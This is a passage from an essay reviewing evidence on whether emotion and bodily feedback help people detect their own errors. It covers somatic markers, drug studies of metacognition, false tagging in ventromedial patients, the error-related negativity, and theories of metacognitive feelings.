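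*The somatic marker hypothesis* (2018), a paper on the body loop, still calls that loop "a key aspect" of the theory. By contrast, the review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes Damasio's theory as a weakened version of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, which held that emotional feelings depend on feedback from the body. It considers the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion "rather overwhelming". Findings from the spinal and autonomic patients support this criticism of the body loop, but they are much weaker evidence against a theory that also allows simulation.

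That broader theory is hard to disprove because researchers can't block every route from the body at once, and the as-if loop would remain even if they could. It becomes easier to test if it includes a claim about when each loop operates. Bechara, who worked with Damasio on the gambling task, has suggested that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. Outcomes in the card game are uncertain, so people with little bodily feedback should struggle with it. The patients didn't, which counts against this version of the theory unless their remaining routes carried enough feedback.

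Studies of people with brain damage could also test the as-if loop. Both loops produce their patterns in the somatosensory cortices, including the insula. Damasio lists these areas, especially those in the non-dominant hemisphere (usually the right), among the structures that markers require. Someone with extensive damage to these areas should therefore lose both real and simulated markers. If such people reliably learned to avoid the bad decks, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

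The early evidence supported Damasio. In another conference abstract, Bechara and colleagues reported that 12 patients with damage to these areas on the right side did badly on the gambling task, while six with damage on the left did not. But damage to the right hemisphere can also make people worse at giving up a mistaken idea. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which patients with such damage read pairs of sentences that made sense together, although one was misleading on its own. They drew more wrong conclusions than healthy people, especially when the misleading sentence came first. People who stick with first impressions will also do badly on the gambling task, because the worst decks look best at the start.

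But when Critchley and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people with pure autonomic failure, they found less grey matter than normal in the insula and the anterior cingulate, another region that helps represent the state of the body. If that weakens the as-if loop, both of these people's loops are impaired, and it is harder to explain why they play so well. A partly shrunken area may still work, though, so this isn't the decisive test either.

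### Drugs that change arousal

The card game tests whether people avoid bad options. People also need to notice when they have just given a wrong answer, which researchers measure by asking how confident they are. Experimenters can give healthy people drugs that alter the chemistry of arousal and see whether their confidence becomes a better or worse guide to which answers are right.

In *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance*, Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017) gave 20 people 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks some of the brain and body's receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal. Another 20 took a placebo, and a third group of 20 took amisulpride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors. Participants watched short bursts of 1,100 moving dots, judged whether the dots were drifting left or right overall, and rated their confidence. The computer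 adjusted the difficulty throughout so that the groups would perform about equally well.

Propranolol made people better at noticing their errors, when it should have made them worse if they needed noradrenaline-driven arousal to do so. The AUROC for their confidence ratings was 1.26 standard deviations higher than the placebo group's, a very large effect. Both groups were about equally confident when they were right, but the propranolol group was less confident when wrong. Amisulpride made no significant difference compared with the placebo.

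Hauser and colleagues suggest that making an error may trigger a burst of noradrenaline, which interrupts what the brain is doing and clears the information it was holding. This could help someone turn their attention to a sudden danger, but it would also erase some of the evidence they need to judge whether their last answer was right.

A later experiment suggested the opposite. Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, tested the same 30 people on propranolol, L-DOPA (which raises dopamine levels) and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. Participants judged which of two circles contained more dots and rated their confidence. Propranolol didn't noticeably change how often they were right, but it seemed to lower their metacognitive efficiency (M-ratio).

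The evidence for this is weak. Ershadmanesh and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which generates many plausible values for the group's M-ratio in each condition. The value was lower under propranolol than under the placebo in 81% of these samples, so given the model and the data, the odds are about four to one that propranolol made metacognition worse. They also report that all 30 participants had lower individual estimates under propranolol, but these are not 30 independent pieces of evidence, because the model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average.

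The two experiments used different tasks and different measures, which might explain part of the disagreement. The different measures probably don't explain all of it, because the 2017 improvement remained after Hauser and colleagues controlled for how well people did the task. Very large effects in groups of 20 also tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. It is still unclear whether propranolol helps people notice their errors, hinders them or does neither.

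Propranolol didn't change people's mood ratings in either experiment, but this doesn't rule out a role for affect. In the 2017 experiment, participants filled in the mood questionnaire before they started the task, so it couldn't have measured brief unease after a wrong answer. Hauser and colleagues also couldn't tell whether propranolol worked through the brain or through its effects on the body, such as on the heart. They suggest testing a drug that blocks noradrenaline only outside the brain. At most, these experiments can show that the chemistry of arousal influences how well people judge their own answers even when their general mood stays the same.

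A study of cortisol, a stress hormone that the body releases more slowly, had a similar result. In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues (2020) gave 22 men 20 mg of hydrocortisone, a synthetic form of cortisol, and 24 men a placebo. The men saw two brief displays of striped patches, decided which display contained a patch with higher contrast, and rated their confidence. The hydrocortisone group had a lower M-ratio than the placebo group in the first three of five blocks, but not in the last two. They didn't report feeling more stressed than the placebo group. The participants didn't know who had received the drug, but the experimenter did.

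*Hot metacognition* also reports poorer metacognitive efficiency after acute stress. So someone who is physically stressed may be worse at noticing mistakes, even if they don't feel stressed. Emotional warnings could still be useful, though. A dose of cortisol raises the hormone's level for the whole session, so the level doesn't indicate which of the person's answers are wrong. A somatic marker is supposed to respond to a particular option. To find out whether that response helps, an experimenter would have to block it without changing the person's general level of arousal.

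### Does doubt need an emotional tag?

Elliot, the patient who went bankrupt, had trusted a business partner whom his relatives thought he should avoid. Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012), in *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, tested whether ventromedial damage makes people more gullible in general. They expected it would because of their "false tagging" theory, which holds that people initially believe every claim they understand and doubt it only after the prefrontal cortex attaches a "false tag" to it. The researchers think these tags are affective, much like somatic markers, and that the ventromedial region is especially important for attaching them.

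For example, someone reads that a suitcase is made in America and at first believes it. Then they remember that companies often exaggerate such claims. This conflict leads the brain to tag the claim as false, which makes them less likely to act on it. If the tagging mechanism is damaged, they may still believe the claim even though they know just as much about advertising.

*Benefit of the doubt* (Asp, Manzel and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which older adults tended to misremember false information as true, but not true information as false. We would expect this if people believe information first and can then fail to doubt it, but it doesn't show that doubt is emotional.

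The 2012 experiment used magazine advertisements based on real ones that the US Federal Trade Commission had ruled misleading. One promoted luggage as being of the "finest American Quality", although it was made in Mexico and only inspected in Tennessee. Six advertisements counted towards the results, and three of them ended with a disclaimer that contradicted the misleading claim. Participants read all the advertisements and then, without looking back, marked what they believed on a scale from 1 (the misleading claim is true) to 7 (it is false).

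| Group | Without disclaimer | With disclaimer | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 patients with ventromedial damage | 3.24 | 4.54 | 3.89 |
| 21 patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex | 4.86 | 5.64 | 5.25 |
| 10 healthy people | 4.83 | 5.37 | 5.10 |

The ventromedial patients were clearly more credulous than both other groups. They had larger injuries than the other patients, but adjusting for this didn't change the result. Their average of 3.89 was still close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that their ability to doubt was weakened rather than lost.

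The ventromedial patients stood out less in their willingness to buy the products than in their credulity. All three groups said they were unlikely to buy. The ventromedial patients were less opposed to buying than the healthy people but didn't differ significantly from the patients with damage elsewhere.

A general reasoning problem doesn't fit the evidence well, though it would be a simpler explanation than a missing tag. The ventromedial patients had an average IQ of 108.5, compared with 104.7 for the other patients, and the two groups did about equally well on memory and reading tests. Asp and colleagues therefore rule out a general reasoning problem as the cause.

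A narrower problem, trouble letting go of an old rule, is harder to rule out. On a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, the ventromedial patients averaged 22.1 errors from sticking with an old rule, compared with 12.6 for the other patients. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the scores varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real one. Patients with this problem might also have trouble letting go of a claim they have just read. This would resemble the ventromedial patients' difficulty with reversals in the gambling task, and it needn't involve emotion.

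The disclaimers raise another difficulty for the theory. They appear to have increased scepticism in the ventromedial patients about as much as in the other groups, although the comparison is rough because the advertisements with disclaimers were for different products. If doubt required a tag that these patients could no longer produce, a disclaimer shouldn't have helped them at all. Asp and colleagues could answer that some of the mechanism survived, or that other prefrontal areas acted as a reserve. Then the theory would predict that ventromedial damage reduces doubt, but it wouldn't predict the size of the reduction.

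Other kinds of brain damage can also leave people with beliefs they ought to reject. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* discusses a theory on which delusions require two problems: one produces a strange experience, and the other stops the person from rejecting an inconsistent or implausible explanation. The second problem need not be affective. Asp and colleagues also cite religious fundamentalism in ventromedial patients as a sign of weakened doubt, but *The neural underpinning of religious beliefs*, a review of lesion studies, links fundamentalism to damage higher up and further to the side in the frontal lobes, and to reduced flexibility and openness.

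Brain imaging doesn't clearly support the theory either. Asp and colleagues cite many experiments in which prefrontal activity increased when something contradicted people's expectations. But *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* reports that activity in the ventromedial region fell more when people disbelieved a statement than when they believed it. If this region produced the tag for doubt, one might expect the opposite. The result isn't conclusive because these scans are too slow to isolate a brief signal and can't show what a change in activity does.

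The advertising experiment is good evidence that ventromedial damage makes people more credulous. The claim that they have lost an *emotional* signal rests mostly on the analogy with somatic markers, because Asp and colleagues didn't measure participants' feelings or bodily responses. Researchers could test this claim by showing the same advertisements to people with pure autonomic failure. If they were as sceptical as healthy people, doubt would not seem to depend on a reaction in the body itself.

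## Is noticing one's own mistake an emotional event in the brain?

People who press the wrong key in a reaction-time experiment usually realise it at once. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) note in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* that these people show visible or audible frustration. The frustration might alert them to the mistake, or it might come after they have noticed it. The sequence can take less than a second, so asking them won't settle which came first, but electrodes on the scalp can track brain activity that changes this fast.

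### Two brain responses to an error

Many of these experiments use the flanker task. The participant sees a row of letters such as SSHSS and presses one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. The letters on either side, called flankers, suggest the wrong key. Participants know the rule and can see the letters, but *Metacognition in human decision-making* reports that they can still get more than 20% of these rows wrong under modest time pressure.

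An error produces two changes in voltage at the scalp, which researchers usually make visible by averaging many trials. The first, the error-related negativity (ERN), is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head. It begins around the moment of the keypress and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. Its most likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. This region takes part in both emotional and cognitive processing, so researchers can't tell from the ERN's location whether it is emotional. The second, the error positivity, occurs roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error and is strongest further back on the head.

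The error positivity is more closely tied than the error-related negativity (ERN) to whether people know they have made a mistake. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) cites many experiments in which the error positivity was larger for errors that people reported than for errors they missed. The evidence on the ERN is mixed. Yeung and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to look away from something on a screen but sometimes glanced towards it and corrected themselves without realising. The ERN was as large after these unnoticed errors as after noticed ones. But *Error awareness and the insula* discusses other experiments in which people were more likely to miss an error when the ERN was small.

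### Detecting errors from conflict

Yeung and colleagues explain the ERN without mentioning emotion. In their account, the brain keeps processing the letters after the finger has moved. Someone who presses too early, influenced by the flankers, soon identifies the middle letter correctly, and this activates the correct response. For a moment the incorrect and correct responses are both active, and the ERN reflects the conflict between them.

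In their computer model of the task, conflict is the product of the two activations:

$$\text{conflict} = a_{\text{correct}} \times a_{\text{wrong}}$$

The model also multiplies this by a constant, set to 1 here. On a clean trial, the correct response might have an activation of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.05, so conflict is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. When a correction follows an error, the wrong response might still be at 0.6 as the correct one reaches 0.5. Conflict is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, nearly seven times as high. The product is the same whichever response is correct, so a monitor can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

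The formula also shows that a monitor that can detect slips would still miss mistakes that nothing else in the system contradicts. If someone misreads the middle letter and never gets better evidence, the wrong response might stay at 0.9 and the correct one at 0.05. Conflict is again 0.045, just as on a clean trial.

People's behaviour fits this account. In experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, young adults took about 250 milliseconds on average to correct an error by pressing the right key, but about 700 milliseconds to press a separate key that meant "I made an error". Some corrections began within 20 milliseconds of the mistake, which is probably too soon for anyone to have detected it first, so the correct response was apparently already under way.

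The model also explains why the ERN is larger after errors on rows like HHHHH, in which all the letters agree. This result seemed to contradict the model, because conflict ought to be greatest when the flankers disagree with the middle letter. In the model, however, an unambiguous row activates the correct response faster after a slip, so there is more conflict at that point. On difficult trials that people get right, the conflict comes before the keypress. Yeung and colleagues therefore predicted an earlier negative wave from the same part of the brain on those trials, and found one in an experiment with 16 people. It peaked 144 milliseconds before the ERN, exactly the interval in the model, although the model was less accurate about the relative sizes of the two waves.

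Yeung and colleagues then tested whether conflict could work as an alarm. In 1,000 simulated trials with 90 errors, one setting caught 75% of the errors and gave false alarms on 4.5% of the correct responses. Because correct responses were far more common than errors, only 62% of the alarms were true. The main problem was leftover conflict from correct trials. When the monitor ignored roughly the first 100 milliseconds after each response, the best setting caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. Rabbitt's participants caught 80% to 95% of their errors when they had enough time, and 7% to 9% of their alarms were false.

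A simple calculation can detect slips about as reliably as people do. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that people detect them the same way.

### Errors as worse than expected

People also produce a wave resembling the ERN when someone else tells them they were wrong. *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) describes an experiment in which participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed and learned a little later whether they were close enough. Negative feedback produced the wave even though two responses were no longer competing, which the conflict account doesn't explain.

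Holroyd and Coles propose that the ERN reflects the kind of prediction error that the simple card-playing program used to learn which decks to avoid. When something turns out worse than expected, dopamine neurons fire less. On their theory, this drop changes activity in the anterior cingulate, which produces the ERN and helps the brain choose better actions next time.

In a reaction-time task, this signal has to appear before any feedback. *A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks* (Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues, 2005) presents a model with a monitor that receives information about both the stimulus and the response. The monitor learns that some combinations, such as seeing an H and pressing the key for S, lead to bad results. Suppose it predicts a value of 0.8 while a trial is going well, and has learned that this combination is worth −1. When the combination occurs,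 its prediction changes by −1 − 0.8 = −1.8, and this sudden drop is the error signal. If it had predicted only 0.1 because an error was likely, the change would be −1.1. This fits evidence that the ERN is smaller when errors are especially likely, although the conflict model can account for that evidence too.

The alarm also makes the model respond more slowly on later trials, which improves its chance of being right. A larger alarm produces more slowing, and Holroyd and colleagues found the same relationship in data from 15 students.

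Holroyd and colleagues say that the monitor detects states with negative valence. Someone who defines affect as a valenced state could therefore see its signal as a small part of affect, as with the card-playing program. But the signal doesn't have to be felt. Holroyd and Coles reject the older idea that dopamine activity represents pleasure, because of how that activity changes as monkeys learn. At first, a monkey's dopamine neurons respond when it receives a reward. Once the monkey learns that a light predicts the reward, the neurons respond to the light instead, before there is anything to enjoy.

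### Are errors unpleasant?

The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Bruce Bartholow and Jacob Hirsh think these accounts leave out the important role of emotion. They argue that conflicts and errors cause a brief burst of negative affect, which draws attention to the problem and gives people the energy to deal with it. On their view, the unpleasantness is part of what makes people exert more control, rather than a by-product of noticing a mistake.

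Errors affect the body. *Anxiety and error monitoring*, which defends a similar view, lists several reactions: the heart slows, the pupils dilate, the palms sweat and the muscle that produces a frown contracts. Changes in heart rate and sweating are weak evidence of unpleasantness, since they can also occur when something merely attracts a person's attention.

The startle reflex is a more specific measure. People blink when they hear a sudden loud noise, and they blink harder when they are afraid. In *Errors Are Aversive* (2008), Greg Hajcak and Dan Foti used this reflex to test whether errors trigger a defensive reaction. *Revisiting Defensive Motivation and the Error-Related Negativity*, by Bland, Bradford and colleagues, explains that 31 young adults did a flanker task with arrows while hearing unpredictable bursts of noise. Participants startled more strongly after errors than after correct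 responses, and those with larger ERNs had stronger defensive reactions to their errors.

This is good evidence that errors are aversive, though the sample was small. Bland and colleagues describe plans to repeat the experiment in many laboratories. The result is much weaker evidence that the brain uses this aversion to detect errors, because the noise came about 300 milliseconds after the response, when the ERN had already peaked. People with a more sensitive error detector might have stronger defensive reactions simply because the detector triggers them.

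Frowning begins sooner. *In Your Face* reports that the frown muscle was more active within 100 milliseconds of an error than after a correct response. This is about as early as the ERN, so the frown is unlikely to be a reaction to consciously noticing the mistake. But the experiment didn't record the ERN, so it can't show whether the two responses share a source. At most, the result suggests an emotional reaction could begin at about the same time as the ERN.

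Another line of evidence is that anxious people tend to have larger ERNs. The search for one meta-analysis, *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring*, initially found 75 studies and datasets on the subject. A newer meta-analysis, *Flanker task parameters are related to the strength of association*, examined why the relationship is stronger in some flanker experiments than in others. The type of response participants had to make mattered, but whether they saw arrows or letters made no significant difference. A statistical test found no sign of publication bias among the studies that compared the two kinds of stimulus.

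The relationship with anxiety therefore doesn't depend only on which symbols appear on the screen, but it doesn't show that anxiety produces the ERN. Anxious people might pay closer attention to the task or care more about getting it right. The ERN also grows when experimenters reward accuracy over speed. Supporters of the affective account can say that errors then matter more to people, but the conflict model produces the same result without affect. A larger ERN doesn't necessarily mean that the brain detects errors more reliably.

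### Blaming the drink

Inzlicht and Al-Khindi (2012) tested this more directly by using a placebo to change people's affect and checking whether the ERN changed. Cano Rodilla, Beauducel and Leue (2016), in *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors*, describe the experiment and their own attempt to repeat it.

All 40 participants in the original experiment had a drink that supposedly contained a herb that improves thinking. Some heard that it could also make them tense and anxious and raise their heart rate, so they could blame the drink if they felt uneasy after a mistake. The others heard that it had no side effects. Participants then saw a rapid series of letters and had to press a key for M but not for W, or the reverse. They had to press on 85% of trials, so they often pressed when they shouldn't have.

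People who could blame the drink had smaller ERNs. The difference was large, at roughly 0.8 standard deviations, and accounted for about 15% of the variation between participants. Yet both groups performed about equally well. Inzlicht and Al-Khindi concluded that the ERN depends on negative affect and can vary independently of cognitive performance.

Cano Rodilla and colleagues repeated the experiment with 99 people, 48 of whom could blame the drink. This gave them about a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. They again found no difference in performance, but this time they found none in the ERN either. They worked only from the published description, so they might have missed an important detail of the procedure. A smaller effect could also still exist. Even so, the larger experiment should count for more, and I don't think the original result is now strong evidence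 for the affective account.

*Placebo Analgesia Affects Brain Correlates of Error Processing* gave people a placebo for pain. Among 18 participants, the placebo had no significant effect on the ERN, but the error positivity increased in those who responded to the placebo. If the ERN mainly measured how unpleasant an error is, one might expect a placebo that reduces pain to reduce the ERN too. But a sample this small could miss a modest change, and relieving pain may not make errors much less unpleasant.

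These experiments also don't show that changing the ERN changes whether people notice their mistakes. Even if the original placebo effect were real, people might detect just as many errors with a smaller ERN.

### Becoming aware of an error

Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, treat becoming aware of an error as a decision. In their account, the brain gathers evidence after a response that the response was wrong, and the person becomes aware of the error when that evidence reaches a threshold. Steinhauser and Yeung proposed that the error positivity reflects how much evidence has built up. They tested this in a task where people judged brightness and reported their mistakes, sometimes under pressure to be fast and sometimes to be accurate, which should change the strength and timing of the evidence. Dumsky and colleagues count this experiment among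 the direct evidence for the idea. A review by Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, reaches a similar conclusion.

The evidence could come from seeing the letter more clearly, feeling a finger move to the wrong key, or sensing the heart slow. Conflict could also contribute, in which case the ERN would reflect one of the inputs to awareness.

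Dumsky and colleagues tested whether awareness needs that input. Their version of the flanker task had three keys, and the flankers always indicated a wrong one. On a third of trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter, so participants couldn't know the right answer. But if they pressed the flankers' key, they could work out that they had made an error.

Of the 33 participants, 21 did this reliably. They reported 82% of these errors, compared with 84% of the same kind of error when the middle letter was visible. When they pressed one of the other two keys, which was a pure guess, they usually said they were unsure. Their detected errors produced a clear error positivity but no clear ERN. The other 12 participants missed most of these errors, although they noticed ordinary ones about as well as everyone else. Perhaps they relied on the correct response becoming active instead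 of applying the rule about flankers.

The ERN may not have been entirely absent. No answer was correct when the middle letter was hidden, so Dumsky and colleagues had to compare those responses with correct responses from other trials. They found no difference from trials on which the letter was visible for 133 milliseconds, but a small one from trials on which it was visible for 250 milliseconds. They attribute the discrepancy to differences between the two sets of correct responses. If they are right, people can become aware of an error by reasoning about it, without an ERN.

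Affect might still contribute to that awareness. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that bodily reactions could link detecting an error to becoming aware of it, but they didn't measure any such reactions. In some brain scans described in *Error awareness and the insula*, the front of the insula, which helps represent the state of the body, responded specifically to errors that people noticed. This fits the suggestion, but it fits the opposite order just as well, since noticing a mistake could cause the bodily reaction.

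Dumsky and colleagues cite a study of people with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate, an area that Yeung and colleagues associate with emotion. The patients' rapid error monitoring was impaired, but they could still report their errors. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the area's emotional processing makes people aware of their mistakes, though damage to one area needn't remove all of a person's emotional reactions.

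Affect could also change how much evidence people need before they report an error. Someone who dreads mistakes might need less than someone who doesn't mind them, and so catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

### What the unpleasantness might do

Detecting the error is the least supported of affect's possible roles. Even in Inzlicht, Bartholow and Hirsh's account, the brain must register a conflict before the conflict can cause negative affect. Yeung and colleagues similarly argue that if the ERN were an emotional response to an error, we would still need to explain how the brain detected the error. Conflict and prediction errors are possible explanations, and neither requires a conscious feeling or bodily reaction.

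More plausibly, affect arises with or just after detection and changes what people do next. *In Your Face* found that more frowning after an error went with slower responses afterwards, and *The face of control* cites several studies suggesting that affective processes help people increase their control after a conflict. Unpleasantness could help because a person who has noticed a mistake still needs a reason to stop and do something about it.

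However, there is little evidence that people need the unpleasantness for this. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* notes that even awareness has inconsistent effects on later behaviour. In one experiment, people slowed down more after errors they had noticed but weren't more accurate on the next trial. Researchers assume that emotional reactions make these adjustments stronger, but it is unclear how motivation affects awareness. The model built by Holroyd and colleagues, which has no body to react, also slows down after its errors.

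Yeung and colleagues suggest that conflict monitoring and affect may be the same process. Conflict makes people more alert at first, but they may give up on the task if it continues. We might observe and experience these changes as arousal and frustration. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the error signal or the emotion comes first. The view would also imply that even a program that multiplies two activations and adjusts its behaviour accordingly has the computational basis of affect.

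All this evidence concerns simple slips, where people know the rule and usually have the information they need to correct themselves a moment later. It is less clear what could warn someone who feels a piece of reasoning is wrong but has no better answer to compare it with.

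## Are feelings of doubt a form of affect, and can they be trusted?

A student who has finished a long calculation may feel that the answer is wrong before finding any mistake. Psychologists call this a feeling of error, one of several metacognitive feelings, which seem to concern a person's own thinking. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014), in *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions*, describe a friend who felt uncomfortable and slightly sad as he left a French railway station by car. He gradually realised that he had forgotten something, but he did not work out until after the drive that he had left his favourite hat on the train.

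Other metacognitive feelings are reassuring. Quiz contestants often press the buzzer before they have remembered the answer, because they have a feeling of knowing it. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define the feeling of rightness as the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. Experimenters often ask people to rate this feeling, and a low rating indicates doubt.

### Where the feelings come from

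In the 1960s, the psychologist Joseph Hart studied people who couldn't remember an answer. They were more likely to pick it out from a list later if they had felt they knew it. Hart suggested that the brain has a monitor that can inspect a memory even when the person can't retrieve it.

Koriat (2000) argues in *The Feeling of Knowing* that people know nothing about their memories beyond what they can retrieve, but that even a failed search turns up clues, such as a first letter or a related fact. The feeling of knowing gets stronger as more clues come to mind and as they come more easily. People can't tell directly which clues are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

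Suppose one question brings six clues to mind, five of them correct, and a harder question brings only two. The feeling of knowing the answer is stronger for the first question, as it should be. But someone trying to name the capital of Australia might think of six facts about Sydney and have just as strong a feeling, although the capital is Canberra. Koriat thinks the feeling is usually a fair guide because most of what people remember is correct. In one of his experiments, though, the more strongly people felt that they knew an answer, the less likely they were to know it.

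Confidence in an answer depends on similar cues, especially how easily the answer came to mind. This explains how people can doubt an answer without having a better one to compare it with, since a slow, difficult search gives them reason to suspect any answer it produces.

### Rethinking an answer

The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues proposed that a weak feeling of rightness prompts people to think again. They had people answer a reasoning problem as fast as possible, rate how right the answer felt, and then answer again with unlimited time. Faster answers felt more right, and people reconsidered less when an answer felt right.

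Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, used the same method with 40 students, who judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from their premises. The students rated how right their first answers felt on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.9 for answers they later changed and 5.4 for answers they kept. They also spent longer on the second attempt when the first answer had felt less right (r = −.44).

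Response time was only weakly correlated with the feeling of rightness (−.17), which would account for about 3% of the variation in the feeling. Stewart and colleagues also slowed the computer mouse on half the problems. This added about three seconds to each first answer but made no noticeable difference to how right it felt. The feeling therefore seems to depend on how quickly an answer comes to mind rather than how long it takes to give.

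A difficult problem could cause both doubt and rethinking, so these results don't prove that one causes the other. It is also unclear whether the doubts were justified. By the paper's scoring, accuracy rose only from about 60% to 62% between the first and second attempts, but this scoring may be faulty. The paper labels as invalid the argument that no puppies are cobras and some snakes are cobras, so some snakes are not puppies. That argument is valid, and the paper's example of a valid argument of the same type is invalid.

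People rely heavily on these feelings, whether or not they are accurate. Koriat describes an experiment in which students answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and chose which answers to submit under rules that rewarded accuracy. Confidence correlated with submitting an answer at .97 when students had to recall the answers and .93 when they only had to recognise them. With correlations this high, people who are confident in a wrong answer will usually submit it.

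### Hot, cold or not about thinking

Researchers disagree about whether metacognitive feelings have valence and whether they concern a person's own thinking. The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks they do both. In her view, doubt is a negative evaluation of how one's own mental activity is going. She argues that this doesn't require a concept of thinking, because humans and other animals can monitor their attempts to get information without representing their mental states as mental states (Proust, 2019).

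Others have called these feelings "cold". Sabine Stepper and Fritz Strack argued in 1993 that feelings such as effort, familiarity and surprise have no fixed valence. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, take the opposite view, based partly on a later experiment by Strack and Sascha Topolinski. People read sets of three words, some of which had a hidden connection, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam" (the sea). The connected sets increased activity in the smiling muscle and inhibited the frowning muscle.

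This suggests that thinking feels slightly better when things fit together. But the smile could be a reaction to a feeling that has no valence of its own. The same problem arises when a word is on the tip of someone's tongue. Fernández Velasco and Loev count this as a negative feeling, and people often find it frustrating, but the frustration may come from not finding the word. The psychologist Anne Cleary even found that people in this state were more likely to assume good things about the missing word, as if the feeling were pleasant.

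The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that uncertainty can be an emotion but denies that it is about one's own thinking. In some experiments, animals seem to monitor their own uncertainty, for example by opting out of difficult trials. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, think these animals are only estimating risk. On this view, an animal can opt out because it expects a choice to turn out badly, without noticing anything about its own mind. A student's unease could likewise be about the answer and not the reasoning behind it.

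*Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* objects that people's feelings of certainty vary in ways that their probability estimates don't. For example, someone may know that their lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and still not feel certain that it will lose. The same person may feel certain that they locked the door, although they would admit that they are wrong about such things far more often than one time in a million.

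In *Epistemic feelings, metacognition, and the Lima problem*, Greely (2021) criticises a different part of theories like Proust's, the claim that these feelings come from a distinct, primitive mechanism with its own inputs. Greely sees no need for such a mechanism but allows that the feelings may still be a form of metacognition that doesn't use concepts.

A warning signal can work even if Proust is wrong about all of this. An estimate that an answer is risky can make someone check it, even if the estimate doesn't represent their thinking and no separate mechanism produced it. The dispute about valence matters more here, because it bears on whether ordinary doubt counts as affect. I think the evidence favours the view that at least some of these feelings are mildly pleasant or unpleasant but, as with simple slips, it doesn't show that the valence detects the problem.

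### Valence as expected progress

Fernández Velasco and Loev offer a more exact account of what the valence measures. They start from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and tries to reduce its prediction error, the mismatch between what it predicted and what it got. They propose that the valence of a feeling is the rate at which the brain *expects* this error to fall. In simplified form,

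$$v = \frac{E_{\text{now}} - E_{\text{expected}}}{t}$$

where $E_{\text{now}}$ is the current error and $E_{\text{expected}}$ is the error the brain expects after time $t$. A positive $v$ feels good and a negative $v$ feels bad.

Imagine three people trying to follow the same mathematical proof, with made-up amounts of error:

| | Two minutes ago | One minute ago | Now | Expected in one minute | $v$ per minute |
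|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Carla | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ana and Ben are equally confused now, but Ana feels hopeful and Ben feels hopeless. Carla understands the proof much better than Ana but feels worse about it because she has stopped making progress.

Fernández Velasco and Loev illustrate these changes with the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." Most readers find it confusing, which feels slightly unpleasant. When they get the hint "parachute," the sentence suddenly makes sense, and the confusion gives way to a pleasant feeling of understanding. Something similar happens when a person tries to remember the capital of Nepal. At first they expect to succeed, so the feeling of knowing is positive and encourages them to keep searching. As the search drags on, they expect less progress and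 the feeling fades.

If this account is right, valence helps people decide whether to continue what they are doing, but it is a poor measure of whether they are wrong. A detective who settles on the wrong suspect may find that one clue after another seems to fit. Her prediction error falls quickly, so her theory feels better and better. A detective with the right suspect may feel discouraged because a new witness has complicated the case.

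The account is hard to test because nobody can observe the brain's expected error directly. Most of the evidence that Fernández Velasco and Loev cite comes from experiments that measured something else, and they acknowledge the worry that predictive processing is flexible enough to fit almost any result. They say it would count against their account if a study modelled the expected rate and found that it didn't predict how good or bad people felt, or how strongly.

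Calculating the expected rate takes only a subtraction and a division. Programmers often use a similar quantity, based on past progress, when they have a neural network stop training once its error on a set of test examples is no longer falling. This procedure can be explained without assuming that the program feels discouraged. Fernández Velasco and Loev treat felt valence as equivalent to the expected rate, but they also think that the brain processes that regulate the body help produce these feelings. They could therefore deny that calculating the rate is enough to make a program feel anything.

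### When wrong answers come easily

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) suggests that biased answers like this can seem right because they come easily, so people see no need to check them. How easily an answer comes to mind is least useful for detecting mistakes when wrong answers come as easily as right ones.

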